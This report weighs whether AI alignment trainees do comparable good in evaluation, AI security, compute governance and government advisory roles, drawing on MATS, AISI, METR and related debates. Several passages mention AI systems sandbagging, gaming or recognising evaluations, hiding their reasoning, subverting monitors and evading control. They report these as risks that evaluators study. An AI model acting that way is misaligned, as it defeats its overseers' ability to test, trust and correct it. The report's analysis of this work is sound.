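# Alignment trainees who move into AI security, evaluation and government work

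## Who the trainees are and what work is on offer

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of it happens at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest happens at nonprofits, universities and a few government bodies. Programmes such as MATS, ARENA, SPAR and Astra train newcomers to do this research and call their participants fellows or scholars. In this report, a trainee is anyone who has completed one of these programmes.

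The programmes train more people than alignment teams hire. Many who don't get a research post consider four related kinds of work: testing AI models, securing AI systems, governing the chips AI runs on, and giving technical advice inside government. People in the field disagree about whether these jobs fully count as safety work or are a consolation prize.

### The training

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a good example of the format. Its summer 2026 round ran from June through August and was its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows worked in Berkeley or London, normally for 40 hours a week over twelve weeks. Each had a research project and at least one mentor, typically a researcher at an organisation such as Anthropic or the nonprofit Redwood Research. Fellows and mentors met for at least an hour a week and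 exchanged messages between meetings. Most fellows also met weekly with a research manager on the MATS staff, who helped them plan their work and solve problems. MATS paid a stipend of $15,000, plus housing, meals and a computing budget.

The training centers on a research project, with workshops and seminars alongside it. In the largest group of empirical mentors, the round opens with a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences, and start on an assigned project in the second week. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end. They therefore practise narrowing a question until they can answer it in a few months, running experiments quickly, and writing up what they find.

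The subject matter depends on the mentor. Neel Nanda's fellows work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and might look for ways to detect deception. Another group works on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if its goals were wrong, for instance by monitoring its written reasoning. The Alignment Research Center wants mathematicians to work on a theory of how neural networks produce their behaviour. One group builds benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, which is closer to a security job than to alignment research in the narrow sense.

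About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 round, and about 120 received offers. Applicants chose among five tracks: empirical work, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. According to MATS's analysis of the selection, a language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and the remaining applicants were scored against rubrics. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counted for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%, so general software engineering made up about a tenth of the total score. MATS also discounted research experience by up to 40% if it was far from an applicant's chosen area. The top 600 or so applicants went on to the mentors, who ranked their own applicants.

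Trainees are therefore a highly selected group, but MATS chose those on its main technical track for their research promise. Its selection formula gives no separate weight to security experience or knowledge of how a government works. That may change somewhat, since by September 2026 MATS had a systems security track covering topics such as data centre protection and physical hardware checks.

About three quarters of fellows continue past the first twelve weeks into a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS estimates that these extensions account for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme.

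### Why many trainees get no research post

The main constraint is supervision. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented juniors and too few senior people to direct them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, so extra money alone does not create junior posts. Employers therefore hire people who need very little supervision. When choosing candidates, they rely most on having worked with them or on a reference from a researcher whose judgement they trust.

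A programme can take people whom an employer cannot, because a mentor supervises a fellow about an hour a week for three months, while an employer has to supervise a new hire with no end date. Some interviewees added that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close guidance, and independence is the quality they most need to be sure of.

Trainees also face obstacles unrelated to mentors. Some large organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more staff. Frontier developers tend to choose from among their own engineers when filling posts that involve building safety measures into products. AI agents now do much of the coding that juniors once did, and senior engineers get more out of the agents because they notice bad code. The organisations expected demand for juniors to carry out technical work to fall within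 two to five years.

MATS presents all this as a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it raises money to ease the shortage it describes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an evidence review on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly reports strong pipelines of young researchers and a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor them. Because the field is small, both accounts may rest on some of the same employers. Still, if they are roughly right, a rejection from an alignment team is weaker evidence about a trainee's ability than it would be in a field with enough mentors.

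### The four kinds of work

An evaluation is a test designed to measure what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluators work for organisations independent of the developer, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models or review safety claims. The duties in METR's 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, give a fair idea of the work. The evaluator connects a new model to a scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and works on a task in steps), runs it on tasks and reads the transcripts for errors, including bugs in the test that may make a model fail at something it is able to do.

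Part of the skill is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and fine-tuning to get a model to show its full ability. After the runs, evaluators make graphs and write up the results for the developer's published safety documents or for a regulator. They also coordinate a lot with contacts at the developer, and may have several evaluations under way at once. In its job listings, METR (2026) separates this work from research science, and it was hiring mainly for the evaluation work.

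Government AI institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models, offer similar work for different readers. The two that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre that was called CAISI until it was renamed CAISSI in 2026. Before the name changed, CAISI advertised for a technical staff member to run evaluations of American and foreign models, maintain the software for them, follow trends in AI development and explain the findings to officials.

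AI security means protecting AI models and the systems around them from theft, tampering and misuse. The most valuable thing to steal is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. Much of the daily work is ordinary engineering. In July 2026, AISI advertised for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, who would write reusable cloud configurations that are safe by default, manage identities and secret keys, and sign software so that tampering can be detected. The engineer would also work out how an attacker might get into new evaluation pipelines as researchers plan them, write response plans, and test those plans with exercises.

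Little of that work involves studying a model, but some other security posts do. *AI security*, by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, divides the field into defence against outside attackers, AI control, and the verification of rules and agreements. Daily work in control research could be very similar to work at MATS, unlike work on tamper-evident packaging for chips.

Compute governance uses policy and engineering to track, limit or verify the use of the chips that train and run AI. The technical detail matters because small errors can defeat a rule. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives the example of the first US restrictions on chip exports, in October 2022, which covered chips above a set level of performance. Within months, Nvidia had a version of a restricted chip for Chinese customers, with the same underlying design but one specification changed just enough to put it below the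 limit.

Much of the work is reading, writing and talking. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advertised for compute policy researchers (*Researchers / Senior Researchers*) to study subjects including the scale of chip smuggling and technical measures against it. The researchers work on long studies, but also write policy memos at short notice, answer questions from officials and seek out people at agencies and AI companies. Some of the output is more technical, such as a report featured in IAPS's *Compute Policy* that sets out a design for verifying the location of existing chips without revealing private information. 80,000 Hours warns that people in governance posts may spend more time discussing technical subjects than building anything, and that some find this frustrating.

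Of the work on offer, technical advice inside government is the least like a research project. Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent a year with a US senator's Commerce Committee team through TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists in Congress. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* (2026), Nickelson describes a pace that alternates between a "mad dash" and calmer periods for legislation, letters, meetings over coffee and longer projects. Nickelson prepared memos for hearings and contributed to bills, including one on testing AI. AI was only part of the portfolio, which also covered broadband, social media and telecommunications.

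Employers do not keep to these four categories. The advert on Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* page describes a job at AISI designing hacking challenges for AI systems, which is both security work and evaluation. According to EU Careers (2026), the EU's AI Office wants technology specialists to run model evaluations and to investigate possible breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, alongside legal and policy experts. The US Department of Commerce has all four kinds of work. Its CAISI has teams for agent security, cyber evaluation, briefings to government and voluntary standards, though none was hiring at the end of September 2026, and its Bureau of Industry and Security handles the chip export controls.

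The border with alignment research is also unclear. AISI lists alignment and control among its research areas, and Joseph Bloom, who trained under Nanda at MATS, heads a team there that works on interpretability, among other things. 80,000 Hours classes AI control as a branch of security, while MATS places it in the empirical track with interpretability. The same work can therefore count as the research a trainee hoped to do or as a move into a neighbouring field, depending on who classifies it.

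### Two meanings of "consolation"

A job may be a consolation because the person wanted a different one more or because it does less good. People in this debate tend to confuse these reasons, although the first is a fact about the person's preferences and the second is a judgement about the job's consequences.

Geoffrey Irving chose to leave Google DeepMind for AISI, where he became chief scientist, though he had other options. In an earlier essay for AISI, he explained that safety work at a developer also speeds up AI progress, and that this had made him uneasy. But in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls thinking at the time that he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, because he believed most of the research he cared about fitted better inside a developer, with its closer access to models. He now calls that "a bad take" and thinks independent research has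 far more scope than he had allowed for.

Irving took a job he wanted while expecting to give up work he valued, and later decided he had been wrong to expect that. His experience is a poor guide to an ordinary trainee's, because he arrived as a research director and wrote the piece partly to attract successors. But it does show that someone can want a post without rating its research prospects highly.

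The more common worry is the reverse case, in which every alignment team turns a trainee down and she takes a security job instead. That job is plainly a consolation in the first sense. It may or may not be one in the second sense, because her disappointment doesn't affect whether the model weights she protects are stolen.

Whether a job is "less good" also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the alignment post the trainee wanted is useful to funders and programme directors, because they can decide what to train people for. That comparison matters less to a trainee who has no such offer. It is more useful for that trainee to compare the job with the options actually open to them, such as another year of applications, independent research on a grant, or an ordinary software job.

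Both comparisons use counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a post and what would have happened otherwise. If an equally good candidate would have taken the post, the difference may be close to zero, however important the post is. Impact also depends on whether posts are available, what the employer can change, and transfer, meaning how much skills from alignment training improve performance in another kind of job. A first post also builds career capital, the skills, reputation and contacts that make a person more useful in later posts, so a job that achieves little this year could still be the right one to take.

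The question is whether a trainee without an alignment offer would do about as much good in one of these four kinds of work as in the research post and, if not, whether that work is still the best thing they can do.

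## The view that these roles are safety work in full

Some prominent advisers, trainers and employers in the field think a trainee can do as much good in these jobs as on an alignment team. 80,000 Hours says of both AI security and technical governance that, for someone well suited to it, the work "may be the best way for you to have a social impact". In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving wrote that he expected to have much more impact there than on a developer's safety team, because technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than the rest of the field. He added that it would be bad if every safety researcher made the same move, so his argument was about where one more researcher would be most useful. AISI had a little over 30 researchers that spring and now has more than 100 technical staff, so the shortage may have eased.

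All these people and organisations have some stake in whether the roles count fully as safety work. AISI recruits for the jobs, MATS trains people for them, and 80,000 Hours has been recommending them. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence, and the case has to rest on their arguments. Each of the four main arguments depends on a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

### Security failures

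80,000 Hours writes that "most of the worst-case outcomes from AI are downstream of security failures". Its examples include a rogue state that steals model weights to carry out cyberattacks, terrorists who get a model to help design a virus, and an AI that quietly subverts the systems meant to monitor it. The view also depends on security staff being able to make such failures less likely. If both claims are true, security work helps prevent the disasters that alignment researchers worry about, so it is safety work for the same reason that alignment research is.

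The argument is most convincing for work that prevents the theft of model weights. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors how customers use it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model unmonitored and train the refusals away, a problem that AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes for models whose weights are public. Much of the developer's safety work would no longer apply to the stolen copy.

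Theft of a model's weights would also defeat a decision to hold the model back. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed releasing its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and began working with a few partners to find and fix bugs in critical infrastructure first. That head start would have shrunk or disappeared if someone had stolen the weights.

The word "most" is harder to defend, because 80,000 Hours uses "security failure" very broadly. An AI that subverts its monitors has defeated a security measure, but it also has the wrong goals, so an alignment researcher could call the same disaster an alignment failure. The list also includes a major power conducting a secret training run, which better security at Anthropic or OpenAI would not prevent. Without such cases, the claim covers theft, tampering and misuse. Those may still account for many of the worst outcomes, and the argument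 holds if "most" is weakened to "many".

The argument also depends on good security keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers for long enough to matter. According to a 2026 finding on AISI's *Blog*, two leading open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to use, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Guarding a new model's weights therefore protects a lead in hacking of only some months, though that may be long enough to repair a lot of software.

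Finally, a job has to be relevant to threats of this kind. 80,000 Hours itself leaves out many jobs that employers call AI security, because they look more like "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools". It considers that work useful but much less neglected.

### Checking what developers claim

Developers earn money by releasing models, and they publish their own accounts of how safe those models are. Officials and customers have to rely on these accounts but usually cannot see the evidence behind them. An outsider with the right skills and no stake in the release can test the claims. Outside evaluators therefore give other people a reason to believe the results, which a developer's own safety team can't do, however good its research is.

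Joseph Bloom, who leads AISI's Model Transparency team, makes a related case in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*. He argues that governments willing to act on AI will need people who already know which norms and regulations work. If governments are unwilling, he says, evaluators can still expose flaws in developers' safety arguments and show that protections fail, which creates pressure for somewhat better ones. He cites METR's review of a report on sabotage as an example of this influence. Bloom was recruiting for his team when he wrote this, and he offers it as a quick personal view.

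Bloom also thinks AISI's staff have good incentives, because they cannot have significant conflicts of interest and many senior staff could work at a frontier developer but have chosen not to. He concedes that junior staff may want to impress developers in the hope of a job. This matters for trainees in particular, since someone who is only doing evaluation work until a developer hires them has the most reason to go easy on that developer.

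This view rests on the access these roles provide. AISI tests some models before release, and according to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, Bloom's team can study the written reasoning of models from several developers. Few outsiders have similar access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers can influence what the assessors cover and publish. Miles Brundage left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote independent audits. The case for such audits in *Scaling Laws* (2026), a conversation between Rozenshtein and Brundage, includes examining whole companies as well as individual models.

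Access might improve soon. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. But the accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the companies will hire the auditors who check them. The accord will probably create work for evaluators, but whether it makes developers' claims more trustworthy depends on what the auditors get to see.

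Even full access would not be enough if the tests stopped working. AISI's advert warns that models may detect and game evaluations, hide their reasoning, or behave differently when observed. An evaluator could then unknowingly give a false assurance, which might be worse than giving none.

### Rules and treaties

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use restricted chips through the cloud. 80,000 Hours takes the vote as evidence that agreeing on a goal is the easy part. Whether a rule achieves its goal depends on technical details, as Nvidia's redesigned chip had already shown, and too few people in policy understand those details. A technical person who joins them can therefore make the difference between a rule that works and one that doesn't. If the rule reduces the danger from AI, that person has done safety work.

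Treaties are an even clearer case, because two countries that would both prefer to slow down may keep racing if neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Engineers could help by building chips that prove their identity and location with cryptographic signatures, or packaging that reveals tampering. Some trainees already work on this. Naci Cankaya, a physicist who studied AI hardware and supply chains at SPAR and MATS, now works on verification at MIRI, a nonprofit, to make international agreements on AI possible.

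Other fields offer precedents. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, whose author works at the evaluation organisation Transluce, describes how infrared imaging made methane leaks measurable from space, after which the EU required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Fuel-economy standards for cars similarly depended on a machine that simulates road resistance, which gave regulators repeatable measurements. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to run evaluations with standardised, up-to-date tools, but the essay argues that without shared, reproducible tests, developers largely decide for themselves how to measure their models.

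Policymakers can also promote a technical measure before it is clear how well it will work. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives the example of watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content. Government institutes help prevent such mistakes. In July 2026, according to AISI, a network of institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation.

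All this assumes that governments would act if they knew how. The Transluce essay argues that voters and policymakers already want regulation but lack the means to do it well. The House vote supports that claim for chip exports, where the two parties largely agree. The claim is less clear for rules on developers, because the White House settled for a voluntary accord. Without political will, a well-designed rule may go unused.

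The essay also only partly supports the case for all four kinds of work. It ranks building tools for measurement and oversight above alignment research that ignores governance, but also above ordinary policy jobs, where it argues that technical people give up their main advantage and compete with people who have more policy experience. By that reasoning, a year in a Senate office would be a poor use of a trainee's time. Irving's experience suggests that technical and policy work are harder to separate. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that within days of arriving at AISI he was helping to word the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so that the technical details would be right.

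### Research outside the alignment teams

The last and simplest argument is that research is safety work if it makes AI safer, whoever pays for it, and that many of these posts consist of such research. Few people would dispute the first claim, but the second is true of only some posts.

AISI provides the best evidence for it. Besides alignment and control, AISI's *About* page gives five more examples of its research areas:

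- **Autonomy:** how well AI systems can do AI research, copy themselves and evade control.
- **Safeguards:** how well current protections prevent misuse.
- **Cyber misuse:** how much AI can help with cyberattacks.
- **Human influence:** how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy.
- **Societal resilience:** how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors.

Many trainees already study alignment and control, and autonomy is closely related. The remaining areas deal mostly with what people do with AI or how it affects society. AISI's 2026 output covers the whole range, from new tests of whether models would sabotage safety research to studies of biological models and voice systems.

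Bloom's career shows that someone can move from Nanda's group at MATS to AISI and hardly change fields. He studied computational biology and statistics before training under Nanda. He maintained one software package for studying the inside of models and wrote another, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* profile, and co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for safety research. At AISI his team compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. New hires might use interpretability methods to look for misalignment that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal, or review a developer's safety case before the developer decides whether to release a model. The team's advert lists MATS as useful preparation for its research scientists.

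Bloom is a favourable example, though. MATS features him on its home page, and he had built research tools and co-founded an organisation before he led a team in government. His team also asks applicants for a demonstrated record of relevant work. AISI also employs security engineers who configure cloud systems, and METR has been hiring mainly people to run evaluations. Their work may be just as valuable, but showing that would require one of the other arguments. A trainee would need to ask what a particular job involves day to day, because an employer's list of research areas doesn't include that.

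AISI also funds alignment research elsewhere through the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants and a total of £27 million in funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 were shortlisted. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to a team led by economists at Yale and MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI.

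The fund shows that a government body can treat alignment as part of its own work. It is weaker evidence of jobs for trainees, because the recipients AISI highlights are established researchers, although some may use the money to hire junior researchers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of funding in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

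Irving adds a reason why some outside research could be worth more than another post at a developer. He thinks company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that no single approach to alignment is very likely to work. Independent groups can try what the companies neglect. He acknowledges that some research is still easier inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the newest models' internals. His argument applies to people who would pursue a different approach, but junior hires may not get to choose their approach.

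### What MATS counts as success

MATS used to stand for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", and one of its own pages still uses that name. The current name replaces theory with transparency and security. MATS has also counted "AI safety/security" as a single outcome for its alumni, and its *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* gives one combined figure, 80%, for those working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". An alumnus who protects model weights therefore counts the same as one who studies deception in models. AISI similarly replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025.

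One explanation is that the field has widened. Besides its security track, MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for founding new organisations in autumn 2026. It chooses mentors and fellows for this work, so a fellow who studies chip security and then gets a job in it has done what the programme intended.

The less flattering explanation is that the definition of success has widened. MATS still describes its mission as reducing risks from "unaligned artificial intelligence" and helping people contribute to alignment research. When alignment jobs are scarce, counting other roles as successes keeps the success rate high even if fewer alumni do the work they trained for, and a high rate helps MATS raise money.

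Both explanations could be true of different alumni. The first fits someone who joined the security track in 2026. The second fits someone who trained in interpretability in 2023, failed to find a research post and took a security job that MATS now records as a success. Readers could tell how common each case is only if MATS published results by track and job type, using the same categories every year.

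## The view that they are second best, or better left to others

People who doubt that trainees should move into these jobs give two reasons. Some think the work does less to prevent a disaster than alignment research does. Others think it is so important that experienced security engineers and officials should do it. The first objection is mostly about evaluation, which has a higher profile in the field and more critics than security or chip policy.

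### Measuring a danger without removing it

If an evaluator finds that a model can help someone build a weapon, nobody is safer until a company or a government acts on the finding. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the policy nonprofit ControlAI, bases much of its case on this point. Apollo Research's published account of how audits reduce risk assumes that regulations require outside audits and action after worrying results. The adviser replies that no such regulations exist. The adviser also knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed, and thinks evaluators have diverted money and attention from the campaign for laws that could block or delay models.

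Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a similar complaint in an exchange quoted in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*. She thinks people know too little about frontier AI for any scientific result to persuade lawmakers by itself, so findings have to come with policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replies that experts also use evaluations to keep track of what AI can do. That benefit is real, but smaller than stopping a dangerous release.

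In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that anyone acts on outside findings. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and judged that 211 described a credible hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

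These figures probably overstate how often companies ignore evaluators, because a developer that quietly retrained a model after a warning would count as not having responded. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer made a quiet fix, so even if companies often make them, evaluators can give the public little evidence that their warnings had an effect.

In comments on the ControlAI adviser's essay, several readers disputed the claim about regulations. They pointed to the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice calls for outside evaluations of the most serious risks, and to state laws in New York and California. One added that lawmakers find it hard to require a test before anyone knows how to run it, so some evaluation work has to come before the law. This is a good answer to the charge that evaluation is pointless without regulation, but it relies on regulation that may come later, and a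 single binding action in more than three years is slow progress.

Governments can also act quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic released a public version of its Mythos model about eight weeks after holding the model back, and within days the US government forced the company to disable that version on national security grounds. So a dangerous ability can lead to binding action, although this episode isn't evidence that outside evaluators contributed to it.

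The same essay accuses evaluators of reversing the burden of proof. Its author thinks companies should have to show that their research won't kill everyone, but evaluators let them continue until someone else shows a danger. A commenter replied that the public already bears this burden wherever AI is unregulated, and that evaluators are trying to change that. The commenter cited US drug regulation as a precedent. In 1962, after public outcry over a disaster, the government built on earlier, weaker rules by making manufacturers prove that drugs were effective as well as safe.

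Evaluations can, however, put the burden of proof on developers rather than the public. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify every assumption behind a safety case that rests on evaluations. Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the developer could not defend the assumptions. An evaluator's doubts about a test would then count against the developer.

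### What a test cannot show

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart wrote both that proposal and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) while at MIRI. In the latter, they argue that tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. If a model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can do at least that much. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a better prompt, better tools or more training might have produced a success.

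Their best example is a hacking benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model. The example is also a reason to hire good evaluators, since skilled elicitation exposed the error. But even a very good team has no principled way of knowing when it has found everything a model can do.

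How much this matters depends on the threat. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities. They can have advantages that criminals lack, such as access to a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, so an evaluator's reassurance about misuse depends on the developer keeping them secure.

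A misaligned model acting on its own is harder to assess. It might use abilities that no tester discovered, or hide its abilities by sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that sandbagging could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. Evaluators sometimes test a model in scenarios where it appears able to do harm undetected. Harmful behaviour in these tests reveals a problem, but a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test.

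Evaluations may also come too late. Developers often plan to test for milder abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that both could appear together. A commenter on *Why I think evals are pretty important and most worth* adds that evaluators get a few days to a few weeks before a release, while some disasters could begin during development or internal use. Apollo Research similarly concluded in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving the model-hosting site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

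Apollo's remedy is to place evaluators inside the developer with the same access as employees. That would help with timing, but even with more time, failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, acknowledges that evaluations have limits. He told the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. In *A starter guide for Evals*, he had already compared evaluations to testing in a pandemic, which informs decisions but is "not sufficient".

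The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluations to continue but object to making them the main guarantee of safety, and they admit they have no adequate alternative. Their interim recommendations include outside audits with full access, much stronger security at developers, and limits on development that outsiders can verify. All of these would create more of the jobs trainees are considering. The limits of testing are a strong reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a much weaker one for avoiding evaluation work.

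### Credibility that a developer has not earned

A weak test can do harm if people take it for a strong one. Apollo Research lists "lending credibility to the developers' claims" among the benefits of outside review. Critics worry about cases where the reviewer is too close to the developer, or sees too little, for its conclusion to deserve that credibility.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

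In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, named METR as an example, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for that role. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic could also end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

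If METR has too few people, that is a reason for a trainee to join. But more staff would not fix its lack of authority, and might make a weak arrangement look more convincing.

Job prospects are another source of doubt. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the money and former industry staff that connect many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, to AI companies. The follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment check in the forum's own independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Missing pending offers allows the conflict that Bloom conceded among junior staff, because an evaluator could be negotiating for a job with the company under review.

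Defenders reply that overlap is unavoidable in a small field, and that financial regulators also recruit from the firms they oversee because few other people understand the business. One commenter on the ControlAI adviser's essay thought critics should judge evaluators by what they publish rather than by whom they know. The critics mostly infer bias from incentives, and they don't identify a finding that an evaluator softened. But outsiders would struggle to discover a softened or dropped finding, so the lack of examples is only mildly reassuring. The adviser also says insiders have said they can't criticise developers in public without risking their access.

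The best reply is to make the evaluator's judgement matter less. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own view of the risk and see which evaluators did a poor job. Companies will still insist on some redactions, so readers would have to take part of each report on trust. Even so, a trainee who joins an evaluator that publishes its evidence is much less likely to lend a developer unearned credibility.

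OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

A developer can also gain undeserved credit from a benchmark that doesn't measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this by checking how closely the ranking of 26 chat models by general capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. They calculated each model's capability score from its results on benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and mathematics, using the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models (about 71% of it).

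On MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, it was 62.1%. Benchmarks of general ability correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "alignment" score, and advertise it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

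Their result is awkward for evaluators who build such benchmarks, but it doesn't favour alignment research over evaluation. The two tests measure how much people like a model's answers, which developers had been calling alignment. A high score on a test for dangerous abilities such as hacking, however, is a warning, so no company could present it as an improvement in safety. The paper also gives evaluators useful work by recommending that they report how strongly every new safety benchmark correlates with general ability.

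### The pull of measurable problems

Funders and governments need to see what they are paying for, which favours problems that can be measured. *What's the deal with evals* describes funders as "particularly enchanted" with evaluations. If jobs depend on what gets funded, the hardest parts of alignment could stay understaffed because nobody knows how to measure progress on them.

Wei Dai (2025), a longtime writer on AI risk, presents a stronger version of this worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release a powerful AI while a legible problem remains open, so solving it makes release come sooner and leaves less time for the problems they don't understand. By this reasoning, work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm, while explaining an obscure problem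 so that leaders take it seriously is almost as good as solving it.

The argument depends on leaders waiting to release models until legible problems are solved. One commenter doubted that they do, and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release models regardless, solving a legible problem makes those models safer. Dai also discusses an older counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that researchers may have to solve the visible problems of current models before they can make progress on the obscure ones.

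Even if Dai is right, his distinction doesn't separate alignment research from the four kinds of work. Much of what alignment teams do is legible, and Dai wrote the essay after noticing his unease that a philosopher was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. An evaluator who shows that models can recognise tests is also making an obscure problem visible. Shapira's *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* dismisses companies' tests of their models' "personality" as a substitute for work on the hard problem, and extends the criticism to interpretability, which many trainees study.

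The worry about staffing applies mainly to funders. If alignment teams lack supervisors, as MATS's interviews suggest, a rejected applicant who becomes an evaluator hasn't reduced the number of people working on the hardest problems, but a funder who pays for twenty evaluators and no senior alignment researchers may have.

### Better left to people with experience

Someone can accept the case for AI security and still advise most trainees against it. 80,000 Hours comes close to this view, recommending the career chiefly to people with security experience because they can pick up the AI they need more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. It also considers the problems too urgent for AI specialists to take the time to learn to think like attackers. Employers most need people in infrastructure security, hardware and verification, which few trainees have studied. On the same page,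 however, 80,000 Hours suggests MATS, Astra and SPAR as ways in for people early in their careers, so its advice to them is to specialise quickly.

The same argument applies to government work. An experienced official knows how a department reaches decisions and may need only a technical adviser. The Transluce essay's warning about ordinary policy jobs supports the same conclusion.

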